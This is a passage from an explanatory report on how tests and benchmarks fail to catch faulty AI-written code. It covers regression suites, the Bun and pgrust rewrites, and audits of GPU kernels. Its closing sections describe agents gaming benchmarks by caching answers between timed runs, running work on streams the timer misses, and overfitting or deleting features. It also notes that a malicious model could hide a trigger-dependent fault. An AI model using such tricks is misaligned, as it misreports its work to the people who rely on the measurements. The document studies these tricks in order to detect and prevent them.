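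Splitting the records by date also matches practice, since people optimise software on past data and run it on future data. A random split would put searches from the same afternoon in both sets and make the test too easy. Neither split protects against a change in users' habits after the last record, a risk Luu notes.

### Telling specialisation from overfitting

These cases suggest a two-part test. Someone must have declared the workload the program will run on, and the gain must hold on fresh samples from that workload.

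| Optimisation | Declared workload | Result on fresh samples | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the key as the table position | Whole-number keys with few gaps | Still fast and correct | Specialisation |
| Using the key as the table position | Any keys | Wrong values | Overfitting |
| Recomputing values from a seed | Values that users supply | Wrong values | Overfitting |
| Opus's fast path for two tables | Any number of tables | 0.90× with three tables | Overfitting |
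| FRE tuned to Luu's searches | Luu's searches | 2% faster | Specialisation, if the gain is real |

Someone who knows how people will use the program has to declare its workload before the results are known. Otherwise, anyone could defend an overfitted program by declaring its workload to be whatever it runs fast on. An agent shouldn't write its own declaration, because it can simply describe the benchmark.

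Passing the test doesn't show how the code handles inputs outside the declaration. A store that expects whole-number keys should refuse a text key or send it to slower general code, not return the wrong value. A guard in front of the fast path can do this, and in some cases a machine-checked proof can show that the two paths together behave like the original. The project also has to repeat the timing periodically on recent samples, since a workload card can go out of date within months.

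## How a regression test suite protects behaviour during a rewrite

A declared workload specifies which inputs a program has to handle quickly, but the program usually has to stay correct on every other input too. To check this, most projects rely on a regression test suite that people built up long before any agent worked on the code.

### Where the right answers come from

Many regression tests use stored output from the old program as the expected result. The PostgreSQL database has about 230 scripts that work this way, containing 46,066 queries in total. An agent could rewrite the whole database in another language and the scripts would still apply, because they contain only queries and expected results.

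Many of these queries come from old bugs. A developer who fixes a bug normally adds the input that triggered it to the suite, so that the bug can't return unnoticed. Feng (2026), in *Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?*, writes that PostgreSQL's suite captures thirty years of behaviour and bug fixes, but that developers fixed many other bugs, especially ones that depend on timing, without always adding a test.

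Stored outputs cover only the inputs that somebody picked. Differential testing can cover more, because it can use millions of random inputs if the program is fast enough. Its coverage depends on how the harness generates those inputs. Random bytes almost never form a valid SQL query, so a database would reject nearly all of them without running the code that the agent changed.

Existing test suites have become more valuable now that agents can produce code with little effort. At the database company DoltHub, agents built DoltLite on top of SQLite, a small database that runs inside other programs (DoltHub, 2026). The engineer directing them never read the code, and passing the existing tests was almost the only requirement. In a later post, DoltHub (2026) argues that the tests are now the real asset, because agents could rewrite DoltLite in an afternoon. Test coverage can also guide what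 to rewrite first. Willison (2026) recounts in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* that the browser developer Andreas Kling began porting his JavaScript engine with the parts that test262, a large shared suite, already covered well.

### Someone has to choose what "the same" means

A SQL query without an ORDER BY clause may return its rows in any order. A faster join can therefore return the right rows in a new order and fail a test that compares output as text. The expected results in PostgreSQL's regression tests also include many query plans, which list the steps the database will take to run a query, so a planner that found better plans would fail some tests.

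When rewritten code behaves differently from the original, somebody has to decide whether the difference is a fault. Feng cites Hyrum's law, which says that once a program has enough users, someone will depend on each behaviour that users can observe. That includes the wording of error messages, which other programs may search for. Ye and colleagues require exact equality, but they note that this can be stricter than necessary, for example when callers need a floating-point number only to within some tolerance. The study leaves out side effects such as reading files or calling outside code.

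It can also be unclear whether a change in resource use counts as a regression. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, had a test that fed it a configuration file nested 25,000 levels deep and expected an error instead of a crash. A 2026 rewrite used less memory per level, so it read the file successfully and failed the test. The developers raised the depth to 200,000. This was sensible because nobody wants the old limit back, but an agent with permission to edit tests could use the same kind of explanation to justify changing a test that had caught a real fault.

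### A midpoint that overflows

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by checking the middle entry and discarding the half that can't contain the value. A careful programmer computes the middle as `lo + (hi − lo)/2`, where `lo` and `hi` are the first and last positions that could still hold the value. An agent might replace this with `(lo + hi)/2`, which is equal in ordinary arithmetic and saves a subtraction. The suite's tests search lists of up to a few thousand entries and run every line of the new code, and they all pass.

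Programs often store positions as signed 32-bit integers, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If `lo` is 1,200,000,000 and `hi` is 1,500,000,000, their sum is 2,700,000,000, which doesn't fit. In Java the sum wraps round to −1,594,967,296, so the midpoint comes out as −797,483,648 instead of 1,350,000,000. The search then crashes when it reads from that negative position. In C it might read unrelated memory and keep running.

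Java's standard library contained this fault for about nine years. Joshua Bloch, who wrote the code, described it in *Nearly All Binary Searches and Mergesorts are Broken* (2006). The fault appears only in lists of more than about a billion entries, which few people had when he wrote the code.

Random tests catch a fault only if their inputs include values that trigger it. Comparing the old and new searches on a million random lists of a thousand entries would miss the overflow in the midpoint formula. But if the harness tests the formula alone and draws `lo` and `hi` from the whole range of non-negative integers, about half of the pairs overflow, so the fault appears almost at once.

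An agent in one of Deng and colleagues' experiments made a similar change to xarray, a Python library for labelled arrays. The timed workload printed large arrays, and the agent sped it up by formatting only the first and last rows. The project's tests didn't catch the shortcut because it applied only to very large arrays.

### Line coverage and planted faults

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during its tests. Low coverage is a useful warning, because tests can't catch a fault on a line they never run. High coverage is much weaker evidence that the tests would catch a fault. The tests run the midpoint line, for example, but only with small numbers. A test can also run a line without checking its result.

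SQLite uses a stricter standard, modified condition/decision coverage, and Feng reports that TH3, one of its test suites, reaches 100%. Tests must show that each part of a compound condition can change the outcome by itself. For "if A and B", line coverage may need only one test, but this standard requires three: both true, only A false, and only B false. SQLite's developers say their test code is roughly 600 times the size of the library. Even this standard would not require a test for the overflow, because the midpoint line contains no condition.

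Mutation testing checks the tests more directly. A tool plants a small fault in the program, runs the suite and records whether any test fails. It then restores the code and plants another. The result is a score:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{planted faults that make a test fail}}{\text{planted faults that change behaviour}}$$

The table shows what happens with five versions of the midpoint line and a suite of small lists.

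| Version of the line | Effect | Does a test fail? |
|---|---|---|
| `lo − (hi − lo)/2` | Negative positions | Yes |
| `lo + (hi + lo)/2` | Positions past the end of the list | Yes |
| `lo + (hi − lo)/3` | Right answers, slightly slower | No |
| `lo + (hi − lo)/1` | Right answers, but checks entries one by one from the end | No |
| `(lo + hi)/2` | Fails on lists of over a billion entries | No |

Mutation tools usually change one operator or number at a time, so they would plant faults like the first four but probably not the last. The third and fourth don't change any answer, so they don't count towards the score. The suite could score 100% on this line and still miss the overflow. A project also needs benchmarks, because the fourth version makes searches of large lists thousands of times slower without failing any correctness test.

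A project can check its regression suite by planting the faults that optimisation tends to cause, such as a missing overflow guard or a fast path that accepts too many inputs. If no test fails, someone has to write one that catches the fault before the agent starts. Running the whole suite for every fault can take a long time. According to SQLite's *TH3* documentation, a full-coverage run takes under five minutes, which is fast for such a thorough suite, but at five minutes each, 1,000 planted faults would take about 83 hours on one machine.

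### Running only the tests that an edit could affect

Many suites are too slow to run after every edit. Bun's suite includes tests that start about 10,000 processes or write gigabytes to disk, and these tests crashed the machine several times while agents worked on the rewrite. The agents worked on about 100 randomly chosen test files at a time, and the full suite ran separately, split into 60 parts on Linux.

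PerfAgent runs only the tests that execute the changed code. Deng and colleagues report that this cut the number of tests by 66% to 99% on GSO and by 47% to 98% on SWE-fficiency-Lite, "without missing any correctness regressions".

For changes to Python code, skipping tests that never run the changed code is generally safe, because their results normally stay the same. This doesn't hold for compiled code, which the test selection tool doesn't track.

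This gap partly explains the largest reductions. The 36 NumPy tasks in GSO have an average of 109 selected tests, with a standard deviation of 614. One task must therefore account for more than 3,400 of the selected tests, and the other 35 must average at most about 14 each. Much of NumPy is written in C, so the tool probably skipped many tests that exercised the changed code.

Removing unreliable tests, as Deng and colleagues did, can also greatly weaken a suite's protection. For the four tasks from Transformers, a library of AI models, this cut the average suite from 13,148 tests to 1,744 before any selection.

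Ten of PerfAgent's 100 final patches on SWE-fficiency-Lite failed the task set's own correctness tests. Test selection may not explain all ten failures, since some runs could have run out of budget before the agent repaired a known failure. Still, the result doesn't fit well with a claim that the selected tests miss nothing.

### What program repair found in 2015

Researchers in automatic program repair met the same problem years before coding agents. The repair tool GenProg started with a buggy program and a test suite containing at least one failing test. It made random edits, mostly by deleting statements or copying them from elsewhere in the program, and accepted any version that passed every test. Its developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 real bugs.

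Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined GenProg's patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. Some of the original test scripts had checked only that the program exited normally, not that its output was right. GenProg had produced a patch that really passed the tests for only 18 of the 105 bugs, and a correct patch for only two. Most of the patches amounted to deleting functionality, and some introduced security holes.

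Qi and colleagues built a tool called Kali that could only remove functionality. Its patches passed the tests for 27 bugs, more than GenProg's did, but were correct for only three. Deleting a feature is an easy way to stop it from failing a test. It also makes a program faster, as Shopify's engineer found when an agent deleted files to shorten the build.

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues tested programs repaired by automated tools on a second, independent suite. The repairs were unlikely to raise the share of these tests that a program passed. If a program already passed most of them, a repair was as likely to break a test as to fix one. Suites with better coverage led to better patches, so coverage is a useful guide but not a guarantee. Novice programmers also overfitted to the tests, and the tools did no worse.

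An optimising agent starts in a better position than GenProg because the harness can run the old version to generate as many expected outputs as it needs. Today's models can also analyse what code does, which GenProg could not. But the acceptance rule still can't distinguish a correct change from one that is wrong only in behaviour the tests don't cover.

### Bun's rewrite from Zig to Rust

In May 2026, a team of agents translated all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, directed them. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He mainly wanted to get rid of crashes and memory leaks, not to make Bun faster.

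Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests could check the rewrite. The Linux suite had 60,624 tests with about 1.4 million checks. In the first full run, 972 of roughly 4,200 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. Sumner merged the rewrite after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had checked that the tests were running.

Some critics suspected that the agents had edited the tests until they passed. In a Hacker News thread under a comment by xiphias2, Sumner said that the merge had changed 28 test files, mostly by adding tests, and that nobody had deleted a test file or removed a check from an existing test.

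The suite caught many problems, but users and developers have since found 19 regressions, all now fixed. Sumner describes four of them in detail. The last column is an inference from the cause he gives for each.

| Change in the new version | Result | Test that would probably have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary step sat inside a debugging check that Rust leaves out of release builds | Live reloading broke in some React projects | The same case, run on a release build |
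| A text conversion no longer accepted an odd number of bytes | Reading certain files crashed Bun | One file with an odd length |
| The limit on stored file names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272 | Large projects crashed | A project with more than 270,272 names |
| Bun processed colour codes after inserting package names instead of before | A stray letter appeared after a name | A comparison of the exact printed text |

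Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. An agent translating line by line can easily introduce such a difference, and a reviewer comparing the two versions can easily miss it. As with the midpoint, high line coverage wouldn't have helped with the file names, because the limit matters only when the numbers are large.

The new release fixes 128 bugs that are still present in the last Zig version. A test suite that required memory use to stay the same would have preserved a leak. Building the same small project 2,000 times in one process took 6,745 MB of memory in the old version and takes 609 MB in the new one.

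Sumner measured speed separately and found that five web-server benchmarks ran 2.8% to 4.8% faster and three build jobs ran 2.2% to 4.7% faster. Gains this small are close to timing noise, but all eight workloads ran faster, so the gains are probably real. The cause is less clear. Feng reports that Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, attributes the gain to link-time optimisation, a compiler technique that Zig already supported. If so, Bun could have gained the speed without the rewrite.

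### PostgreSQL's tests and an eightfold slowdown

Michael Malis and Jason Seibel used agents to rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust, in a project called pgrust. Malis describes four attempts in *Postgres in Rust*. In the first, agents added one feature at a time, using the regression tests as a list of what to build. After about four weeks, the new database passed 96% of the tests.

The agents could not pass the remaining tests, mainly for the query planner, because they had given the database a slightly different internal structure, which caused dozens of small mismatches. Malis realised that replication and backups might have just as many undetected differences, and he abandoned the code. Passing 96% of the tests had made the project look much closer to finished than it was.

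He and Seibel then used a conventional tool, c2rust, to translate the C code mechanically. The result passed every regression test and ran at about PostgreSQL's speed, but it was 5.3 million lines of Rust without the language's safety guarantees. A third attempt, to turn this into ordinary Rust, failed because agents had translated the same data types in incompatible ways. The fourth attempt passed 100% of the regression suite but was about eight times slower than PostgreSQL.

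No regression test failed because of that slowdown. The suite compares results and checks running time only against time limits.

Feng checked pgrust's reported 100% pass rate on the PostgreSQL regression tests. He had Claude compare 18 of the test files, including many of the expected outputs, with the official versions, and they matched byte for byte. But the public test runner ran its scripts one at a time, whereas PostgreSQL's runs about twenty sessions at once. The public runner also turned off the setting that forces data onto the disk, which is normal for regression tests but means they show little about whether data survives a power cut. In *pgrust passes 100% of the Postgres regression tests*, Malis reports that pgrust also passes the separate isolation tests, which check how simultaneous transactions affect one another, and warns that pgrust isn't ready for production.

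Later checks found faults that the suite had not exposed. In a comment on Hacker News, Malis described two weeks of comparing individual functions in pgrust with the C originals, partly by proof and partly by running millions of inputs through both. The comparison covered about 15% of the database and found around 100 bugs in pgrust. By then he was releasing a newer, faster version, and he didn't say how many of the bugs were also in the version that first passed the suite. Even so, the number of bugs suggests that a pass on 46,066 queries leaves a lot unchecked.

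The same work found about 20 bugs in PostgreSQL itself. In one, rounding errors meant a point could be neither above, below, nor level with the centre of a region. When the old and new programs disagree, the old one is usually but not always right, so a person still has to check which is correct.

Feng argues that pgrust succeeded only because it translated PostgreSQL's source code, which preserves odd-looking checks that no test covers. He calls the first attempt a clean-room rewrite, which isn't quite accurate because the agents could read the original source. Still, the comparison suggests that following the old code closely protects behaviour the tests don't cover. Agents do much worse when they have only a finished program to work from. The best score in October 2026 on Vals AI's *ProgramBench* (2026), which asks models to rebuild programs from their compiled form, was 18.5%.

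An optimisation can't always follow the old code closely, because the speed often comes from a new algorithm or data structure. For the faster pgrust, Malis replaced several major components, including the part that executes queries. Malis reports that this release was 10 times faster than the previous one and 30% faster than PostgreSQL on transaction benchmarks. Luu trusts pgrust's benchmark figures because he knows Malis, though he hasn't looked into the details. The new components have no line-by-line counterpart in the C code, so their correctness depends much more on the tests.

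## Wrong GPU code that passed its tests

The best evidence on how often faulty AI-written code passes its tests comes from GPU kernels. Each kernel has a reference implementation that anyone can run, usually in PyTorch, a library for building AI models. Research groups have also published thousands of AI-written kernels that passed the usual tests, so others can retest the same code more strictly. Kernels are also easy to get subtly wrong, because a single one may run as two million threads that have to divide the data correctly and wait for one another at the right moments.

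### The standard check

Many of these kernels come from KernelBench, a set of 250 AI workloads written in PyTorch. A model has to write faster kernels for them. The test harness generates five random inputs, all with the same size and number format, and runs the old and new code on each.

Requiring identical outputs would reject many correct kernels. Computers round after each addition, so a kernel that adds the same numbers in a different order gets a slightly different total. The harness therefore accepts an output $x$ if it is close enough to the reference output $y$:

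$$|x - y| \leq a + r|y|$$

Here $a$ is the absolute tolerance and $r$ the relative tolerance. KernelBench originally set both to 0.01. It now uses 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit ones.

### A row of three numbers

Softmax is an operation that turns a row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1:

$$y_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

If a kernel reads each row in blocks of four, a row of three numbers leaves one empty slot that the kernel must fill. It should use minus infinity, because $e^{-\infty}$ is 0 and adds nothing to the sum. If it uses 0, it adds $e^0$, which is 1. For a row of three zeros, it then returns 1/4 for each number instead of 1/3.

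A row of 256 numbers fills its blocks exactly, so the kernel is right on every such row, and testing more random inputs at that width will never expose the bug. Even a test at another width can miss the bug, because its effect depends on the values in the row. If the row contains a 10, whose exponential is about 22,000, the extra 1 changes the answers by less than 0.005%.

### Nine planted bugs

In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) planted this bug and eight others among 24 kernels. The others include a forgotten square root and a matrix multiplication that overwrites its running total instead of adding to it. All nine imitate documented mistakes by language models, but none comes from model output, so the experiment can't show how often models make them.

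Sarkar tested the kernels in two number formats and at various sizes, including awkward ones such as 3 and 1,025. The reference used 64-bit arithmetic, which makes its rounding errors negligible. These tests caught all nine faulty kernels and cleared the 15 correct ones. The padding bug caused failures in 13 of 30 tests at mixed sizes and none of 10 at ordinary sizes.

Sarkar reports that the standard check passed all nine faulty kernels. This is hard to reconcile with a companion study, *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026), in which five of the same bugs failed every test, even at ordinary sizes. One of the five multiplies negative inputs by 0.1 instead of 0.01. For an input of −1, the error is 0.09, about nine times what even KernelBench's original tolerance allows. Sarkar attributes such passes to loose tolerances, but those tolerances would have to be much looser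 than KernelBench's. There is much stronger evidence that the padding bug can pass.

### An audit of 2,638 accepted kernels

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, examined model-written kernels from a public training set. The kernels are in Triton, a language for GPU programming. The system that produced them had recorded a speedup for each one. The data has no separate label for correctness, so Shah and Shrestha take the recorded speedup as a sign that a kernel was accepted.

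They wrote twelve conditions that a correct kernel should meet, ten of which applied to these kernels. The table shows five of them. Each percentage covers only the kernels to which that condition applied.

| Condition | Kernels that failed |
|---|---|
| Infinities and invalid values in the input have the same effect as in the reference | 34.2% |
| Right answers on varied inputs, including zeros and very large or small numbers | 23.6% |
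| Right answers at other sizes | 18.1% |
| A 32-bit running total when the inputs are 16-bit | 13.8% |
| Identical output on five repeated runs | 4.9% |

Overall, 62.1% of the kernels broke at least one condition, and 39.5% failed a check that involves no tolerance. These kernels mishandled infinities or invalid values, gave different outputs on repeated runs, reused the memory of an earlier result, or failed to run. One matrix multiplication kernel was 4.04× faster because it returned the same block of memory on every call, so each new result overwrote the last one.

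KernelBench's original check accepted 2,472 of the 2,638 kernels, including 1,487 that broke at least one of the new conditions. Only 14 kernels met all the new conditions but failed the original check. With the tighter tolerance for 32-bit numbers, 1,263 kernels still passed KernelBench's check and failed the new one.

The new conditions are sometimes too strict. Shah and Shrestha traced 31 disputed kernels by hand and found that 16 were plainly broken, eight were wrong only under a tight tolerance, and seven were out of scope. They chose the 31 to cover every type of failure, so these proportions don't give a corrected rate for the whole set, but 62.1% probably overestimates the share of broken kernels.

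The rate also depends on the collection. In a second collection, written in NVIDIA's CUDA language, 20.2% of 213 kernels broke a condition unrelated to number formats. Most of these failed at other sizes, and only one gave a wrong answer on varied inputs at the original size.

### Whether infinities matter

Floating-point arithmetic has a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for results such as 0 divided by 0. Normally, any calculation that uses a NaN produces another NaN. But suppose a kernel replaces negative numbers with 0 using the rule "keep x if x > 0, otherwise return 0". Because NaN > 0 is false, the kernel turns a NaN into 0, while PyTorch's version returns NaN.

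Of the 1,043 kernels in the 39.5%, 868 fail to pass on a NaN or an infinity. Without this condition, that share falls to 8.7%, and the share with any violation falls from 62.1% to 42.9%. Much of the headline result therefore depends on whether users care about such values.

Shah and Shrestha answer that each kernel is supposed to be a drop-in replacement for a PyTorch module. If the module passes on a NaN and the replacement returns an ordinary number, the behaviour has changed, even if someone might prefer the change. They also have a practical reason, because a NaN at around step 250 alerted them to a faulty formula when they were training a model with 1.1 billion parameters. A kernel that replaced the NaN with a number could have let the training continue on corrupted values.

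This is a good argument for kernels used in training, but a weaker one for kernels that run a finished model on inputs known to be finite. *Kernel Contracts* (2026), which supplied the classification behind the twelve conditions, lets a developer declare that a kernel accepts only finite inputs. A kernel with that declaration would not violate its specification by mishandling an infinity. These kernels had no such declaration, so the original module's behaviour is a reasonable default. However, 39.5% is not the share that would give wrong answers in everyday use.

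### A wrong loop that random inputs hide

Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) used a narrower definition of a bug in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*. They examined 6,988 CUDA kernels from a 2025 archive, all of which had passed the standard check. Their tool picks one position in the output and uses an automated solver to search for any input that makes the old and new programs produce different values there.

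The tool found bugs in 600 kernels, or 8.6%. Of these, 226 compute the wrong result, and the tool produced an input that proves it for each. The other 374 break the rules of GPU programming, for example by letting one thread read a value before another has finished writing it. Such a kernel may give correct results on one machine but not on another. The tool reached no verdict on 3,047 kernels, so the bug rate among those it could judge was 15%. The archive also contains many near-duplicates, so one mistake can be counted several times.

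In one task, the program takes the smallest of 16 numbers at each of 64 positions, adds up the 64 results and applies the GELU function to the sum. The faulty kernel ends a loop one step early and adds up only half of the results. With random inputs, the smallest of 16 numbers is nearly always negative, so the full sum and the half sum are both strongly negative, and GELU turns strongly negative numbers into almost exactly 0. Across 400,000 simulated outputs, the largest difference between the correct and faulty programs was 0.0005, far below the tolerance of 0.01.

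Making the random inputs larger would probably not help, because the smallest of the 16 would still be negative. The bug becomes visible only when the half sum is above about −2.7, which never happened in the simulation.

### Testing the validators

*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested six validators, the programs that different systems use to accept or reject kernels, on 716 kernels from seven collections, including some built as controls. The paper's own audit checked whether each kernel gave the right outputs, whether it did the main work itself instead of calling a library, and whether its timing was genuine. The audit reached a verdict on 569 kernels and passed 172 of them.

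Of the kernels that a validator accepted and the audit could judge, 51.7% to 66.9% failed the audit, depending on the validator. Each validator also rejected 9 to 21 of the 172 good kernels.

Most of the failures involved library use. In the two main collections, 51.9% to 67.5% of the accepted kernels left core work to an existing library, while 4.0% to 10.1% gave wrong outputs. The ban on libraries was the study's own policy, and the prompts behind these kernels had set no general ban. A ban makes sense when testing whether models can write kernels, but someone who just wants the right answer quickly has little reason to object to a library call. Human reviewers, who allowed openly declared library use, put the share of bad kernels at 44.2% to 51.6%, compared with 56.1% to 70.8% in the audit.

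The table shows the effect of a tighter tolerance on the two main collections, which contain 96 kernels that passed the audit. The last column is calculated from the study's counts.

| Validator | Tolerance | Accepted kernels with wrong outputs | Good kernels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelGYM | 0.01 | 9.1% | 0 |
| CUDA-Agent | 0.01 | 8.4% | 2 |
| MusaCoder | 0.01 | 8.7% | 2 |
| DeepReinforce | 0.01 | 10.1% | 2 |
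| KernelBench | 0.0001 (0.01 for 16-bit) | 4.1% | 8 |
| robust-kbench | 0.00001 | 4.0% | 12 |

The share of accepted kernels that were wrong was about half as large for the two validators with tighter tolerances, but these validators also rejected more good kernels. Tightening the tolerance from 0.0001 to 0.00001 seems to have brought almost no improvement. The validators differ in other ways too, and a rejection can mean that the validator couldn't run the kernel, so tolerance may not explain the whole difference.

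### The case that testing can't work here

In *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (2026), Martínez and Sorensen argue that testing is "hopelessly inadequate" for GPU kernels. They work on Kuiper, a system for writing kernels with machine-checked proofs.

Agarwal and colleagues' main example is KernelBench's softmax task, which turns each row of 393,216 numbers into fractions that add up to 1. These fractions average about 0.0000025, and none can exceed 0.000007. The test's absolute tolerance is 0.0001, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes. KernelBench also accepted a kernel that skips half of the output and one that stores every value one place too far to the right. In their own experiments, Agarwal and colleagues found two AI-written kernels that passed this task without doing the required computation. A separate check for cheating missed both because it looks for library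 calls, and these kernels made none.

The check also rejects correct kernels. Martínez and Sorensen submitted a textbook matrix multiplication for a task in which each output is the sum of about a million products. The kernel failed with a maximum difference of 53.5. It added the products from left to right, while PyTorch used another order. When they switched to a summation method that compensates for rounding, the difference fell to about 0.03.

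They describe the correct outputs as being of order one, but rounding errors of 53.5 would be consistent with much larger outputs. A million products of random numbers between 0 and 1 would add up to about 260,000, which would make the error 0.02%, twice what the tolerance allows. Five AI-written matrix multiplications also failed, because Triton by default rounds 32-bit inputs to fewer digits before multiplying. They would have passed only if the tolerance had been seven to nine times as loose. All five passed when set to use full precision.

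Better tests would fix some of this. With rows of 256 numbers, the average softmax output is about 40 times the tolerance, so a kernel that returned zeros would fail. Martínez and Sorensen agree that tests should vary the size, the random seed and the distribution of the values, but they doubt that any practical set of tests could cover every interaction between matrix sizes and block sizes. They also point out that a malicious model could write a kernel that works except when a secret value appears in the input. Random tests would almost certainly miss that, though Martínez and Sorensen don't report catching a model doing it. Their argument that testing isn't enough is strongest for deliberate sabotage, since the number of accidental bugs that get through depends a great deal on the tests.

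### What stronger tests recover

Sarkar compared several ways of choosing test inputs on ten faulty kernels and 16 correct ones, with eight tests per kernel.

| Test inputs | Failed tests on faulty kernels | Failed tests on correct kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sizes (128, 256 and 512) | 64% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes | 71% | 0% |
| Small sizes (1, 3 and 7) | 78% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes with extreme values | 99% | 94% |

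These figures count failed tests, not bugs found. Small input sizes exposed all ten bugs at least once, while ordinary sizes never exposed either softmax bug. But small sizes exposed a bug in attention, a core operation in language models, less often than mixed sizes did. A harness should therefore use both small and large inputs.

The 94% false-alarm rate for extreme values arose because the harness counted any NaN in the output as a failure, even if the reference produced the same NaN. Shah and Shrestha avoid this by checking whether NaNs and infinities appear in the same places in both outputs. Their extreme inputs exposed a normalisation kernel that returned NaN for the ordinary number 1,000,000.

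Repeated runs catch faults that depend on timing between threads or on data left over from an earlier call. Shah and Shrestha found 126 kernels whose output changed between runs. One kernel that Li and colleagues audited gave correct output on its first call but not on its second or third.

A precise reference lets testers set the tolerance by measurement. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, measured how far the outputs of correct kernels differed from a 64-bit reference and set each tolerance at 1.5 times a high but typical error. For one 16-bit attention kernel, the new tolerance was 2,184 times tighter than the old one. Across seven faulty kernels, the share of tests that caught the fault rose from 73.2% to 82.4%, but the new tolerances also produced 20 false alarms in 1,882 tests of correct kernels. This method needs a kernel already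 known to be correct, whereas Shah and Shrestha calculate their tolerances from how rounding errors build up in a sum.

Stricter checking also leaves more kernels without a verdict. Li and colleagues used their audit to choose among five candidate kernels for each of 232 tasks, but a kernel passed for only 62. Human reviewers judged one of those 62 kernels bad and had not reviewed another. With the six existing validators, kernels passed for 93 to 210 tasks, but reviewers judged 15.1% to 40.5% of the chosen kernels bad, counting undeclared library use as well as wrong answers. When an agent is optimising code that already works, rejecting a kernel that has no verdict means losing only a possible speedup.

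## Gaming the timer and the tests

An overfitted program is faster on the cases in the benchmark, as Opus's sumcheck kernel was with two tables. Agents can also raise their scores by defeating the measurement, so that the timer misses some of the work or a test passes without checking anything. That speedup disappears once somebody times the program properly, even on the benchmark's own inputs.

A suspicious result may just be a bug. *Omokage* (2026), a study of how agents develop GPU kernels, counts a trick as reward hacking only if it improves speed or score. If a bug makes the outputs wrong but repeated calls take as long as before, the study counts it as a correctness bug.

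### Thirty per cent of attempts on GSO

In November 2025, two of GSO's developers, Shetty and Jain (2025), reported how often agents game its tasks. Their HackDetector flagged an average of 30% of recent models' attempts as reward hacks. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of all attempts, so the tests stopped only about two in five hacks. For OpenAI's o3, hacks that passed the tests made up 30% of attempts.

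HackDetector gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a short rubric that separates real improvement from gaming. GPT-5 judges the case several times independently, giving reasons for each verdict. The majority decides, and the share of votes on the winning side is the confidence score (0.8 for four votes out of five). This score measures how consistently one model answers, so a mistake that GPT-5 makes every time gets full confidence.

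Shetty and Jain checked hundreds of the detected hacks by hand and used them to tune the rubric. Such a check can reveal false alarms but not hacks the detector missed, and they give no error rate for either. Their definition of a hack includes overfitting to the tests and deleting features, as well as tampering with the measurement, so the 30% is not a rate of timer and test gaming alone.

GSO's requirement of 95% of the expert's speedup filtered out many of the hacks, because crude tricks often didn't make the code fast enough. A rule that accepts any speedup lacks this filter.

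### Storing the answer between timed runs

Harnesses usually run a workload many times because single timings are noisy. If every run uses the same input, a program can store its first answer and return it on all the later runs. Suppose the real work takes time $t$, looking up the stored answer takes $c$, and the harness averages $n$ runs. Then

$$\text{apparent speedup} = \frac{nt}{t + (n-1)c}$$

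If a benchmark times the same input repeatedly, an agent can make the program save its output on the first run and look it up on later ones. If the work takes 200 milliseconds and a lookup takes 0.1 milliseconds, the program appears about 95× faster over 100 runs, or 2,000× faster if the harness discards the first run as a warm-up. The program is no faster on any new input, but comparing its outputs with the old program's on the repeated input won't expose the trick, because they are all correct. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports that agents wrote kernels that did this, and that the kernels passed the correctness checks.

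Deng and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a harness can encourage or discourage gaming. Their timing-only agent worked on SWE-fficiency-Lite with a script that repeatedly timed the same workload in one process. It matched the expert on 62 of the 100 tasks, but a detector based on GSO's AI judge flagged 18 of those patches. In 14 of the 18, the agent had stored results or kept some other state between runs. For example, one pandas workload repeatedly combined the same two indexes, so the agent made the function store the combined index.

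Deng and colleagues then changed the script to time only the first run, and ran the agent again.

| Script times | Matched the expert | Flagged as hacks | Left after removing hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run | 62 | 18 | 44 |
| Only the first run | 49 | 3 | 46 |

The number of unflagged successes hardly changed, and the difference between 44 and 46 means little because each version ran only once. But the drop from 18 flagged patches to 3 is hard to attribute to chance. SWE-fficiency's own detector had missed the caching because it checks for a different trick.

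Timing a single run added little noise here, less than 3% of the running time on average, but the measured time includes one-off costs that a warm-up would remove. A harness can keep both the warm-up and the repeated runs if it gives the program new data of the same size each time, because a stored answer is then useless. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a set of GPU kernel tasks, also copies its inputs and controls where they are stored in memory, so that a kernel can't recognise an old input by its address.

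Timing only the first run doesn't fully solve the problem. The full PerfAgent loop also times only the first run, but with Kimi-K2, the detector flagged 14 of the 46 patches that matched the expert on the same 100 tasks.

Some of these caches could help real users, because programs sometimes repeat a call with the same arguments. But the harness repeated the call to get a steadier timing, not because anyone had said that users repeat it. A cache also takes up memory and can return an outdated answer if the data changes.

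### Work that the timer misses

A GPU takes its work from queues called streams, and the main program keeps running while the GPU computes. If the timer measures only the default stream, a kernel can do its work on another stream. The timer then records little more than the kernel's launch time, and the answer is ready when the correctness check reads it. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) cites a report of this trick in 82 of 250 runs of CUDA-L1, a system that writes kernels.

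The direct remedy is to stop the timer only after the whole GPU has finished. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) instead installs each kernel in real AI software and measures how quickly a language model produces text. Later calculations use the kernel's output immediately, so any unfinished work either delays the text or makes it wrong. However, a real speedup in one kernel may barely change the overall speed of text generation.

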